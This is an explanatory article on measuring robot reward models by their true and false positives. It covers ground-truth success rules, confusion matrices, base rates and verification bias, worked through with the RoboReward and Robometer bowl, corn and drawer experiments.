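# Measuring robot reward models by their true and false positives

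## How a robot learns from a reward model

A robot reward model is a learned program that scores a robot's attempt at a task from camera images and a written instruction. Engineers use these models in reinforcement learning, where a system tries different actions and shifts towards those that score higher. For physical robots, the score has mostly come from a person watching or from a rule written for one task. Reward models meant to work across many tasks and robots are recent. The two discussed most below, RoboReward and Robometer, both date from 2026.

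*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a Franka Panda robot arm is told to put the bowl on the table. The table is cluttered, and there is one camera to the left of the arm and another on its wrist. The bowl starts in a tall dish rack, and the gripper hits the rack if it comes in too low. The program that chooses the arm's movements is called the *policy*. It takes in camera images and the positions of the joints and gripper, and outputs the next few movements. One attempt at the task, starting from a reset scene, is called a *rollout* or *episode*. Here a rollout lasts at most 240 steps.

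The team started with π0, a general-purpose robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that had already learned from a large collection of robot recordings. π0 turns random noise into movements. A method named DSRL keeps π0 frozen and trains a smaller network to choose noise that produces better movements. "Policy" here means π0 and the smaller network together, since both determine where the arm goes.

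In *online learning*, the policy makes an attempt, the attempt gets a score, an algorithm updates the policy, and the updated policy makes the next attempt. The training data therefore come from the robot's own behaviour and change as that behaviour changes. A full run on the bowl task took 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes of robot time. That would be only about 42 attempts if each lasted as long as allowed, so each score has a considerable effect on what the policy learns.

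The score is the *reward*. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of the goal, which is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The task affects this formula only through the rewards. If the reward is high when the bowl is on the table and low otherwise, maximising it gets the bowl onto the table. If the reward is also high for a cup on the table, nothing in the goal favours the bowl over the cup.

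In a simulator, the right reward is usually easy to compute. The software already holds the position of every object, so a line of code can check whether the task is done. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a reward, with a bonus whenever an object's position and orientation fall within set tolerances. A line of code can't do the same check for a real robot, which has images and joint angles, because neither directly records whether a bowl is on the table.

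People have worked around this in several ways. Lee and colleagues describe how some label episodes by hand, which requires a person to stay with the robot, and others write reward rules and tune them by long trial and error, which tends to produce brittle rules. Another option is to train a small image classifier for each task. *PAKT* (2026) does this for four assembly jobs, including inserting a peg and seating a memory module. Success looks so different from one job to the next that each has its own classifier, and a fifth job would need another.

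Vision-language models, which are trained on both pictures and text, offer a way to avoid starting again each time. The model receives frames from the attempt and the instruction, and outputs one or more numbers. According to *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), researchers first fine-tuned these models to classify whether a task was complete, then to estimate progress, and then to predict progress and success together. The models get less information than a simulator provides. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* notes that Robometer uses no contact forces or object poses, so it has to infer from pixels whether the gripper has let go of the bowl.

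### RoboReward: one score for the whole attempt

Lee and colleagues built RoboReward by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, at two sizes (4 and 8 billion parameters). It takes the instruction and a video of the rollout and returns a whole number from 1 to 5. The number describes the state of the scene at the end, however long the robot took to get there:

- 1: nothing relevant to the instruction has changed.
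- 2: there is a small change towards the goal, but not enough.
- 3: there is good progress, but the attempt misses a major requirement or more than one requirement.
- 4: the result is in the right place and of the right kind, with a single minor requirement missing.
- 5: the final state meets every requirement.

The line between 3 and 4 needed extra guidance. The score is 4 if the right object is in the right place but a cloth that should have stayed under it has moved. The score for handling the wrong object is less clear. The prompt for checking labels lists this as an example of a 1, but a few lines later it lists wrong object identity as an example of the central mistake that earns a 3. Either way, the score should never be a 5.

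Training such a model requires examples of every score, but the available data are lopsided. Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million robot recordings from many laboratories, consists of demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues gave every episode they drew from it a 5. A model trained only on those episodes could do well by predicting 5 every time. Their second source, RoboArena, is a collection of policy evaluations in which people scored each attempt. It contains failures, but all from one type of robot.

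So the team created failure examples from successful ones in two ways. The first keeps the video and changes the instruction. For example, the pipeline might pair a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove with an instruction to put the pepper on the shelf, which counts as partial progress because the robot did move the pepper, or with an instruction to clean the pot, which counts as no success. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans a series of instructions that the video satisfies less and less well. A smaller Qwen model writes the instructions out, and GPT-5 mini then checks the set and rejects it if the scores aren't consistent.

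The other way keeps the instruction and cuts off the video of a successful rollout early, midway or late. The shortened video becomes an example of little or partial progress, again subject to an automatic check. Adding both kinds of example brought the training set to 45,072 scored episodes.

Both tricks produce failures in which the robot acts competently. A relabelled video shows it doing a different task, and a clipped video shows it doing the right task but stopping early. Neither shows a gripper closing on air or a bowl tipping off the edge of the rack. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) argue in *The Right Kind of Wrong* that synthetic failures in general are easy to make but do not cover the plausible failures that robots actually produce. In RoboReward's training data, those failures come from RoboArena.

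### Robometer: progress and success at every frame

Robometer starts from the 4-billion-parameter version of the same Qwen model, but for each frame of a video it outputs an estimate of progress between 0 and 1 and a probability that the task is complete. Liang and colleagues trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, plus some of people, and deliberately kept failed attempts in the data. Training minimizes the sum of three losses, which are measures of error.

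The progress loss applies to successful demonstrations. In a video of T frames, the target for frame t is t/T, so a frame a quarter of the way through the video is labelled as a quarter of the way through the task. The model assigns a probability to each of ten equal bins between 0 and 1, and its progress estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by those probabilities.

The success loss uses a target of 0 before the task is complete and 1 from then on. People who record demonstrations often let the camera run after the task is done, so the team watched ten recordings from each data source and set a point at which to count the task as finished, typically 80 to 95% of the way through. The loss excludes frames just before completion because they are hard to label. This is a sensible way to keep bad labels out, but it also means the model gets no direct success training on the moments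 that are hardest to judge, such as when the bowl is an inch above the table.

The preference loss involves two videos and one instruction, and the model predicts which video carries out the instruction better. This is how failed attempts get in. Nobody can easily say what fraction of the task is complete when a robot has knocked the bowl over, righted it and dropped it again, but it is easy to say that a clean success beats it. Liang and colleagues build the pairs in three ways:

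- They set a success against a failure at the same instruction, or a better attempt against a worse one.
- They pair videos of two different tasks and keep only one of the instructions. The video that belongs to the other instruction loses, and its progress target is 0 throughout.
- They take a successful video and run part of it backwards, with falling progress targets, to imitate a robot undoing its own work.

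Like RoboReward's swapped instructions, pairing different tasks teaches the model to give no reward for good-looking motion that is wrong for the task. Half of these pairs come from a single dataset, so the model cannot succeed just by recognising the laboratory in the background. How well the model learns to tell similar objects apart depends on how often the data show them in the same scene. The team chose one of its datasets partly because it includes tasks with a lighter and a darker tray side by side.

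Liang and colleagues apply no progress loss to a failed attempt that has no progress label, and their rule for success labels depends on the progress target. Such an attempt therefore appears to affect the success output only indirectly, through the layers that all three outputs share. The direct examples of "not done yet" seem to come mostly from the earlier parts of successful videos and from the artificial failures. This matters in the bowl experiment, where the success output determines whether an attempt counts as a success.

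### Three jobs for one score

The most obvious use of a reward model is to supply the reward. On the bowl task, each step earns a base reward of −1, or 0 if the model declares success at that step. Robometer's progress estimate, between 0 and 1, is added to this, so the total can be positive only on a step where the model declares success. If the estimate stays around 0.5, an attempt that runs the full 240 steps collects about −120, ignoring the discount factor γ, while one that the model declares successful at step 100 collects about −49. These totals are the same whether or not the bowl is actually on the table.

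*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computes rewards from these models differently. It gives Robometer eight frames from a rollout and uses the model's success probability at the last frame. For RoboReward, it takes the expected score (the average of the five possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each) and rescales it to run from 0 to 1.

According to Lee and colleagues, rewarding a failure too much can reinforce the wrong behaviour, and rewarding a success too little weakens the learning signal. Such errors can in principle be corrected. The bowl set-up stores its rollouts and adds the model's rewards afterwards, so a better model could rescore the same videos.

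The score can also end the episode. In the bowl experiment, an attempt stops as soon as the score passes a cut-off set by hand, or after 240 steps if it never does. If the score passes the cut-off while the gripper is holding a cup, the attempt ends before the robot can put the cup down and try for the bowl, and rescoring the attempt later can't recover the missing steps. If the score stays too low after the bowl is safely down, the arm keeps moving, which incurs a penalty for each extra step and might knock the bowl over. RoboReward was trained to score an attempt at its end, but a loop that uses it to decide when to stop has to query it partway through.

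The reward model's remaining job is to advance the robot to the next stage of a longer task. Liang and colleagues had the same arm put corn in a pot and then put the lid on, with up to 200 steps for each stage. When the model marks the corn as in the pot, the instruction changes to putting on the lid, and the base reward rises from −2 to −1 per step so that the robot always gets a better reward by advancing. An error at the first stage therefore affects training for the second. If the corn is actually beside the pot, the robot still gets the better reward and then practises putting the lid on an empty pot. If the model misses a success, the scene resets even though the corn is in the pot, and the policy gets no practice with the lid.

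A score need not do all three jobs. When Lee and colleagues trained a different arm with RoboReward, they used the model only to supply one reward at the end of each episode. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues took the progress part of the reward from Robometer and the success label from a person. So saying that a reward model "worked" in training means little without knowing which jobs it did.

In the bowl and corn experiments the model had all of them that applied, and people stepped in only to reset the scene, which is why Liang and colleagues call the procedure automatic. Resets matter because, as *CRONOS* (2026) describes, robots that go without them for long stretches scatter objects out of reach. No attempt can then succeed, and the policy collects zero reward until a person intervenes. But someone who only puts the bowl back in the rack isn't recording whether each verdict was right. The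 training loop has no source of truth besides the model, so if the model mistakes failures with cups for successes, the robot's log will show them as successes.

Luo and colleagues name the two checks that people rely on in practice to judge whether a reward model is fit to train a policy. One is whether the model separates successful attempts from failed ones. The other is whether the policy's real success rate rises during training. Both checks are reasonable, but the first depends on which attempts someone chose to test, and a policy in training keeps producing new ones. The second comes only after the robot has already learned from the model, and a single success rate doesn't show what the robot does when it fails.

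## What counts as real success

Checking a reward model's verdict requires a second record of the attempt that doesn't depend on the model. *Ground-truth success* means that the robot did the task, according to the simulator's state or a person's judgement. Measuring it requires people to first decide what counts as success, such as how far a drawer must open or how long a stack must stand. Two teams that choose differently could report different error rates for the same reward model on the same attempts.

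### Simulators, people and sensors

Luo and colleagues ran most of their experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and labelled each attempt from joint positions and contacts that the reward model isn't given. The labelling program takes some care to write, but after that, labelling more attempts takes almost no effort, and one of their studies covers 20,992. The program uses the simulator's own data, so any errors come from the rule itself. To count as stacked, a cube must be within 6 mm of the right position, within 12 mm of the right height, and tilted by no more than 20 degrees. A cube that sits steadily 7 mm out of position is labelled a failure, though most people would probably call it stacked.

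Human labels take more time to collect. A single training run in that project uses 5,040 attempts, so at ten seconds per video a person would need 14 hours to label them all. Labelling is more practical on a physical robot, where runs are much shorter. In the bowl run, for instance, the person who reset the scene could have recorded each outcome with a key press.

People also make mistakes, partly because they can't see everything. A person watching a video has no more information about contact forces than Robometer does. The person and the model may also make the same mistake, and the comparison will then count the model's verdict as correct. This could happen if the gripper hides the object and both mistake a cup for the bowl. It therefore helps if the labeller sees more than the model does, through another camera or by standing next to the robot.

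Engineers can also use sensor readings to check for success. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that writes out its reasoning about each step of a video before estimating progress. The robot arms in the paper's experiments report where the gripper is and how wide it is open. An engineer could use those two readings to count a pick as successful if the fingers have stopped short of closing and the gripper has risen 10 cm. This rule would be fast and consistent, but it couldn't distinguish a can from a cup or a jammed finger. For their drawer tasks, Schroeder and colleagues marked the required position with tape, which is cheap and leaves an observer much less to judge. Their rule for picking up a can is looser, requiring the robot to "visibly" lift it.

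### Where to draw the line

Schroeder and colleagues count an attempt as a success if it meets the success condition at any timestep, so a robot that lifts a can and drops it a moment later has succeeded. Luo and colleagues require a stack to hold for the last three control steps of the attempt, with the gripper no longer touching the cube. They would count a cube that stands for a second and then topples as a failure, while Schroeder and colleagues' rule would make it a success.

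Either rule can be reasonable, depending on the instruction. "Touch the strawberry" is finished at the moment of contact, while "put the bowl on the table" describes where the bowl should be afterwards. "Pick up the can" could be judged by either rule.

The rule also has to fit the reward model. RoboReward learned to score the final state, so it should give a low score to a video in which the robot lifts the can and drops it. If the ground truth counts brief successes, that low score will count as an error, even though the model did what it was trained to do. A model that is meant to detect brief successes can also easily miss them. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts across several reward models by hand and found that SOLE-R1's most common type of error, at 34%, was missing a contact or change of state, which can happen between the frames the model is given.

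Evaluators can avoid committing to one rule by recording the whole attempt. For the drawer task, Luo and colleagues record the largest opening as well as the final one, so they can tell whether a failed attempt ever reached the target. This doesn't work if the reward model ends the episode as soon as it signals success, because evaluators then can't know whether the stack would have stood for another three steps.

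Distance raises a similar problem. In simulation, Luo and colleagues require the middle drawer to end at least 54 mm open. On the physical robot they require 6 cm, although they matched the real cabinet to the simulated one at full scale. Schroeder and colleagues put their tape about 10 cm inside the drawer. A drawer 57 mm open therefore passes the first test and fails the other two. The instruction "open the drawer" doesn't specify a distance, though the drawer's purpose might determine one, since 57 mm is probably enough to get a few fingers in but not enough to take out a bowl. Before any training on a reward model, one of Luo's policies succeeded in 17.2% of simulated attempts and 10.8% of physical ones. The stricter physical cut-off may account for some of that gap.

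Sometimes the robot opens the right drawer and another one too. Luo and colleagues count this as a success because the robot did the requested task, but they separately count every attempt that opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm beyond its starting position. Across eight training runs with Robometer as the reward, the success rate rose by 10.0 percentage points, but 5.1 of those points were attempts that opened both drawers, and excluding them would roughly halve the reported gain. With the simulator's own measure of completion as the reward, the success rate rose by 14.5 points, of which 3.7 were attempts that opened both drawers. Forbidding any movement of the other drawers would be too strict, because the robot also nudges them during successful attempts.

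Studies differ on how they score partial completion. Liang and colleagues tested how well reward models detect failures on 100 attempts at seven tasks. 30 of the attempts succeeded and 70 failed. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills, and in the other half the robot stalled or stopped too early. They count partial completion as a failure, along with hovering and oscillating. On RoboReward's five-point scale, holding on to an object that is otherwise in the right place can be a minor fault, which earns a 4, whereas Luo's stacking rule counts an attempt with the same fault as a failure.

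In one example from Lee and colleagues, a robot was told to move a toy monkey on top of a yellow towel, and it ended the attempt holding the monkey in the air above the towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, gave the attempt a 5. Lee and colleagues treat this score as a mistake because the robot hadn't clearly placed the monkey on the towel. That seems right, but a labeller who read the instruction loosely might have counted the attempt as a success.

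### Kinds of failure

A reward model that gives a high score to a gripper that never touched anything has a different problem from one that gives a high score to a gripper holding the wrong cup. The distinction also matters for learning, because training can make wrong-object failures more common while the success rate rises.

Sorting failures requires one more mark besides the success cut-off: a point at which the named object has clearly started towards its goal. For the drawer, 20 mm is a natural choice, since Luo and colleagues already use that distance for the upper drawer. With success at 54 mm, the failures divide as follows:

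- In a *wrong-object failure*, the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction didn't name, while the requested task fails. The upper drawer opens by more than 20 mm and the middle drawer ends less than 54 mm open. This label takes priority over the others.
- In a *no-progress failure*, the named object never reaches the first mark. The middle drawer stays less than 20 mm open throughout.
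- In a *near miss*, the named object ends between the two marks without ever having reached the second. The middle drawer ends at 45 mm, say, and never opened as far as 54. Most partial completion belongs here.
- In a *dropped or undone* attempt, the named object reaches one of the marks and ends below it. The middle drawer opens to 60 mm and slides back to 40, or opens to 30 and slides back to 10.

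The marks change with the task. For the bowl, the first mark might be that it is lifted clear of the rack, and the second might be that it rests on the table with the gripper open. A bowl held an inch above the table at the end is then a near miss, a bowl on the floor counts as dropped, and a cup on the table is a wrong-object failure.

Evaluators must also choose how much the robot has to do with the wrong object for an attempt to count as a wrong-object failure. In the stacking task, Luo and colleagues apply the same rule to both cubes, so leaving the wrong cube leaning against the block doesn't count. In the drawer task, the wrong (upper) drawer has to move only 20 mm, while the correct (middle) one has to reach 54 mm. To check whether the 20 mm cut-off affected their results, they tried eight cut-offs from 5 to 50 mm. Policies trained on Robometer had more wrong-object failures than policies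 trained on true completion at every cut-off, and the difference was 10.9 percentage points at 5 mm and 7.9 at 50 mm.

Before that training, the policy succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts and failed in 424. Of the failures, 72 were wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues put the other 352 into a single category, which mixes no progress, near misses and undone attempts.

### How much a few labels can change

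The same 512 attempts can show how sensitive an error rate is to the success rule. The *false positive rate* is the share of real failures that the reward model labels as successes. Suppose a model labels 42 of the 424 failures as successes, a rate of 9.9%. Suppose also that the drawer ended between 50 and 54 mm open in 12 of those 42 attempts and in no other failures. Lowering the cut-off to 50 mm makes those 12 attempts real successes. The false positives and the failures both fall by 12, so the rate becomes 30/412, or 7.3%.

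A stricter rule has the opposite effect. If only 12 attempts ended between 54 and 60 mm, and the model accepted all of them, raising the cut-off to 60 mm turns those 12 correct verdicts into false positives.

| Drawer must end open by | Real successes | Real failures | Failures the model calls successes | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 100 | 412 | 30 | 7.3% |
| 54 mm | 88 | 424 | 42 | 9.9% |
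| 60 mm | 76 | 436 | 54 | 12.4% |

The model's verdicts are the same in all three rows, but relabelling 12 attempts, just over 2% of the total, changes the false positive rate by about a quarter in either direction. The change is this large because the model accepted all the borderline attempts, which is plausible, since a drawer open by 52 mm looks much like one open by 54 mm. If the model had rejected the 12 attempts between 50 and 54 mm, and its 42 false positives had all been elsewhere, the looser rule would have raised the rate slightly, to 42/412 or 10.2%, and turned 12 correct rejections into missed successes. Moving the 20 mm cut-off for the upper drawer doesn't affect the overall rate, because the attempts still fail and only the kind of failure changes.

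Tests on physical robots are usually smaller, so each label has a larger effect on the measured rates. With 70 failures, as in the test by Liang and colleagues, relabelling three false positives as successes could lower the false positive rate from 7/70 (10%) to 4/67 (6%). Schroeder and colleagues typically evaluate a policy on ten attempts on a real robot, so relabelling one doubtful lift changes the success rate by 10 percentage points.

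It would therefore be useful to know how often two people disagree about the same video. RoboReward's benchmark can't show this, because only one person reviewed each of its 2,831 examples. Lee and colleagues chose a five-level score partly because they say people can apply it more consistently than a continuous one, but the benchmark can't confirm that either with a single reviewer per example.

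The reviewers saw the proposed score and an explanation by GPT-5 mini, and accepted or rejected the score. This saves time, but a persuasive explanation could lead a reviewer to accept a wrong score. GPT-5 mini later came second of 22 models on the benchmark, ahead of the larger GPT-5. Its part in the labelling may have helped, although it also beat GPT-5 on the examples from RoboArena, where the scores originally came from people. Lee and colleagues discarded the examples that reviewers rejected. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it probably removes some of the borderline attempts that a robot in training will keep producing.

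A more informative procedure is to have two people label the same attempts separately, without seeing the model's score. The percentage on which they agree can flatter them when most attempts fail. If each of them called 17% of attempts successes at random, they would still agree about 72% of the time (0.17² + 0.83²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

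Here, 90% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The disputed attempts are worth keeping, because an evaluator can compute the false positive rate twice, counting them all as successes and then all as failures, and report both numbers.

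## Counting true and false positives on the robot's own attempts

The reward model's verdict on an attempt and the attempt's ground-truth label can combine in four ways. A *true positive* is a real success that the model classifies as a success, and a *false positive* is a real failure that it classifies as a success. A *false negative* is a real success that the model classifies as a failure, and a *true negative* is a real failure that it classifies as a failure. A *confusion matrix* is a table showing the number of attempts in each of these four categories.

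Take the 512 drawer attempts again, and the imaginary model that accepted 42 of the 424 failures. Suppose it also accepted 70 of the 88 successes:

| | Model calls it a success | Model calls it a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 70 true positives | 18 false negatives | 88 |
| Real failure | 42 false positives | 382 true negatives | 424 |

Evaluators mostly work with three rates computed from these counts:

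- The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that the model accepts, here 70/88 or 80%.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of real failures that the model accepts, is still 9.9%.
- *Precision* is the share of the model's success verdicts that are correct, here 70/112 or 62.5%.

This model accepts only a tenth of failures, yet more than a third of its success verdicts are wrong, because failures far outnumber successes. Precision is also the only one of these rates that doesn't require looking at the attempts the model rejected.

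Plain accuracy is less useful because a program that always answered "failure" would be correct on 83% of the 512 attempts. The model classifies 452 of them correctly, or 88%.

Each attempt belongs in one cell, no matter how often the training loop queries the model during it. Frequent queries make false positives more likely. The bowl policy chooses eight movements at a time, so a 240-step attempt has 30 natural points to query the model. If the model had a 2% chance of wrongly reporting success at each query, and the chances were independent, it would accept 45% of failed attempts.

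### When "true positive" means a detected failure

In their test on 100 recorded attempts, Liang and colleagues wanted to detect failures, so they treat a failure as the positive case. Their "true positive rate" is the share of failures that a model flags, and their "true negative rate" is the share of successes that it lets through. This is a normal choice for an alarm, but it is the reverse of the usage here. The conversion looks like this, with each figure an average over seven tasks:

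| Model | Published TPR | Published TNR | TPR as used here | FPR as used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAC | 0.95 | 0.10 | 10% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.20 | 1.00 | 100% | 80% |
| RoboReward (4 billion parameters) | 0.69 | 0.63 | 63% | 31% |
| Robometer | 0.77 | 0.70 | 70% | 23% |

GPT-5 mini accepted every success and 80% of the failures, but someone who missed the difference would take it for a strict judge that rejects most successes. VLAC, an earlier reward model trained on 300,000 recordings, rejected nearly everything.

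The same test ranks models by F1, which combines precision and TPR into one number from 0 to 1. Robometer has the highest average, at 0.81. But with failures as the positive case and 70 failures in 100 attempts, a program that flagged every attempt would score about 0.82 on the pooled set. The F1 column also seems to change partway through which outcome counts as positive. VLAC got an F1 of 0 on a task where it flagged every failure, which can only happen if success is the positive case. GPT-5 mini also got 0 on another task, where it flagged no failures, which can only happen if failure is the positive case. The separate true and false positive rates are much safer to use than the F1 scores.

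### Robometer's online experiment

Those 100 attempts were recordings, but Liang and colleagues also compared the two reward models while a robot was learning from them, on the bowl task described earlier. The arm, starting policy and 10,000 training steps were the same for both. A score of 5 out of 5 counted as a success for RoboReward, and a success probability above 0.6 counted as one for Robometer.

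Of the attempts that RoboReward accepted during training, 6 were real successes and 45 were failures. Robometer accepted 18 attempts, and all 18 were real successes. The team then tested each policy on 20 trials:

| Reward model used in training | True positives | False positives | Bowl on table, after training | Corn in pot, then lid, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | n/a | n/a | 20% | 20% |
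| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 55% | 20% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% | 70% |

Liang and colleagues report that Robometer's success rate was 2.5 times RoboReward's on average. That is the mean of the ratios for the two tasks, about 1.5 for the bowl task and 3.5 for the corn task. With the trials pooled, Robometer had 31 successes in 40 and RoboReward had 15 in 40, a ratio of about 2.1.

The counts come from the appendix of the preprint. The version in the proceedings of the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference has the same success rates but no appendix, so it leaves out the counts. Its chart identifies the RoboReward model as the one with 4 billion parameters, the same size as Robometer. The team chose this model as the strongest alternative in their offline tests.

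Luo and colleagues trained policies with the larger RoboReward, which has 8 billion parameters, so the 51 verdicts are not direct evidence about the model they used. It isn't obvious that the larger model would have done better. On RoboReward's own benchmark, its scores are off by 0.67 points on average, against 0.85 for the smaller model. But when Liang's team had both models rank attempts by quality in recordings from new scenes, the larger one did slightly worse (0.47 against 0.50, where 1 is a perfect ranking).

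### What 69 verdicts can support

RoboReward's precision in this experiment was 6/51, or about 12%, and Robometer's was 18/18, or 100%. This difference is almost certainly not due to chance, because if the two models were equally precise, the probability of a gap this large would be far below one in a million.

The exact figures are much less certain. For RoboReward, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 24%. Robometer made no errors in 18 verdicts, but a model that was wrong 10% of the time would also get through 18 verdicts without an error about 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸). The highest error share that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the p that solves

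(1 − p)¹⁸ = 0.05

which is about 15%. So "no false positives" here means that probably no more than about one success verdict in seven would be wrong under the same conditions. Even this treats the verdicts as independent draws with a fixed error rate, although the policy was changing throughout.

Calculating the true and false positive rates also requires the number of successes and failures that each model rejected. Without these counts, we can't tell whether Robometer recognised nearly all of the robot's successes or only the most obvious ones.

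The time limit gives a rough bound on how many attempts the model rejected. An attempt that the model never accepts lasts the full 240 steps, so at most 41 of them fit in 10,000 steps. If the counts cover one full run on the bowl task, RoboReward accepted at least 45 of 86 real failures, an FPR of at least 52%. The real figure is probably higher, since the 51 accepted attempts also took up steps. By the same reasoning, Robometer could have rejected up to 41 real successes, so its TPR could be anywhere from 31% to 100%.

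The two models also judged different attempts, because each judged the policy it was training and the two policies diverged from the first update. One policy may have produced failures that were easier to recognise. When Luo and colleagues applied the same 0.6 cut-off to attempts at their drawer task, Robometer accepted 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-object failures. The 18 correct verdicts come from one task and one changing policy, so someone using Robometer on a different robot shouldn't expect the same result.

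Rescoring the stored rollouts would fix part of this with little effort, since both models could then score both sets of videos. The comparison would be imperfect because RoboReward's videos stop where RoboReward ended the attempt, but it would use the same failures for both models.

The final success rates are weaker evidence about the verdicts than they look. On the bowl task, the rates of 85% and 55% come from 17 and 11 successes in 20 attempts each. If the two policies were equally good, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about .08 (two-sided Fisher's exact test), which is suggestive but misses the usual .05 standard. On the corn task, with 14 successes in 20 against 4 in 20, the probability is about .004, so the gap is much harder to attribute to chance.

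Both tests account only for chance in the evaluation trials. Two training runs with the same reward can also produce policies with different success rates, and the difference can be large when a run has so few attempts. Luo and colleagues trained five policies on Robometer from the same starting point and evaluated each on 512 simulated attempts, but their estimate of the gain in success still had a margin of ±3.4 percentage points. On the physical robot, they ran 120 trials per reward. Success was 17.5% after training on Robometer and 20.0% after training on true completion. The margin on that 2.5-point difference was more than ±10 points, so 20 trials per policy can detect only very large effects.

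More trials wouldn't isolate the reward model's effect. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey by a different team (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), points out that a policy's final performance depends on the reward model, the learning algorithm and the control system together. Another algorithm might have produced a better or worse policy from RoboReward's rewards, with the same 45 false positives.

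### Why did the RoboReward policy improve?

The bowl policy improved from 4 successes in 20 to 11 in 20, even though 45 of the 51 success verdicts were wrong. Some of this improvement could be luck, since Fisher's test gives a p of about .05. But there are also reasons why training could have helped.

The reward depended on RoboReward's scores at every step as well as on the verdict, so an attempt that got the bowl out of the rack could earn more than one that hit the rack, whatever happened at the end. The counts don't measure how good those intermediate scores were.

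The type of false positive probably matters too. On the project's website, Liang and colleagues say RoboReward consistently declared success before the robot had finished the task. If this happens after the bowl has cleared the rack and while the robot is lowering it, the attempt ends as a failure, but the movements so far were correct, and a policy that repeats them is closer to succeeding. The frozen π0 can still supply the rest of the movement if the attempt continues during evaluation.

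Early verdicts are unsurprising from a model trained to score an attempt at its end. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators and found that RoboReward was good at filtering completed attempts but the worst at noticing when a robot had lost progress.

Rewarding the robot for picking up a cup has no such benefit. The paper lists this as a key failure of RoboReward and says it led to early resets and reinforced the wrong behaviour. If most of the 45 false positives were unfinished bowl attempts, the improvement isn't very surprising. But if most were cup pickups, the result is surprising, and the intermediate scores must have contributed more to the improvement.

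The result on the corn task fits this explanation. Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward often marked the first stage as complete when the robot had dropped the corn next to the pot. The robot was therefore rewarded for a miss that another second would not have turned into a success. The trained policy rarely put the corn in the pot, and its success rate stayed at 20%. Two tasks aren't enough to confirm the explanation, but they are a good reason to classify false positives as well as count them.

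### Precision changes with the policy

Precision depends on how often the robot really succeeds, which statisticians call the *base rate*. If s is the share of attempts that really succeed, then

precision = (TPR × s) / (TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s))

Suppose a reward model has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and a policy makes 1,000 attempts:

| Real success rate | True positives | False positives | Precision |
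|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 85% | 765 | 15 | 98% |

The reward model is equally good at telling success from failure in every row. When the robot succeeds on 20% of its attempts, about two-thirds of the attempts the model labels as successes are real successes. When the robot succeeds on 5%, only about a third are. Reward models are therefore least trustworthy at the start of training on a hard task, when the policy has few real successes to learn from.

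Precision rises as the policy improves, even if the reward model never changes. Precision computed over a whole run averages over policies of very different quality, and it makes a reward model look better if its policy happened to improve quickly.

Robometer's 100% probably owes something to this, since its policy ended at 85%. To see how much, it helps to write precision as odds, meaning correct success verdicts per wrong one:

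TP / FP = (TPR / FPR) × (s / (1 − s))

RoboReward's odds were 6/45, or 0.13. Robometer's were at least 5.5, using the pessimistic figure of 15% errors, so the gap is at least 40-fold. If the robot really succeeded in 20% of the attempts that RoboReward judged and 50% of those that Robometer judged, the base-rate terms would be 0.25 and 1, a factor of 4. Robometer's TPR/FPR would still be at least ten times higher than RoboReward's, so base rates alone are very unlikely to explain the result.

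RoboReward's 12% precision is also below the bowl policy's starting success rate of 20%, which is the precision a judge would get by accepting attempts at random. This is probably because RoboReward's own verdicts lowered the success rate. When the model ends an attempt at step 80, the robot can't go on to succeed at step 150, so an attempt that would have been a true positive becomes a false one. The success rate among attempts that a reward model can cut short may be well below the same policy's success rate when it is left to finish.

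### The bias from checking only accepted attempts

People often check a reward model by watching only the attempts it accepted, because there are fewer of them and wrong rewards are the obvious worry. This gives a correct figure for precision, but the same checks are unreliable for estimating anything else.

In the drawer example, the model accepts 112 attempts and rejects 400. A person checks the 112 and finds 70 successes and 42 failures. If the evaluator then assumes that all 400 rejected attempts failed, the TPR comes out at 100% instead of 80%, because the 18 successes that the model missed are counted as failures. The FPR barely changes (42/442, or 9.5%), but the policy's measured success rate falls from 17.2% to 13.7%. If the evaluator instead drops the 400 unchecked attempts, both the TPR and the FPR come out at 100%, because the model accepted every remaining attempt.

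Researchers who study medical tests have the same problem when only patients with a positive result get the definitive examination, and they call it *verification bias*. Checking only accepted attempts favours reward models that reject too much. A model that accepts one attempt in fifty, and is right about it, appears to make no mistakes, even though the policy is rewarded for almost none of its successes.

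A person can estimate the número of missed successes by checking a random sample of the rejected attempts and scaling up. Suppose they watch 100 of the 400 and find 5 successes. Each sampled attempt represents four rejected ones, so the estimate is 20 missed successes and a TPR of 70/90, or 78%, close to the true 80%. But 5 in 100 is compatible with a true share of successes among the rejected attempts between about 1.6% and 11%, which puts the TPR anywhere from about 61% to 91%. The sample has to be random because rejected attempts with high scores will include more successes than average, so scaling up from them will exaggerate the number missed.

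Sampling is hardly worth the trouble for a short run on a physical robot. The bowl run had perhaps 50 to 90 attempts, few enough to label them all.

### What a study should record

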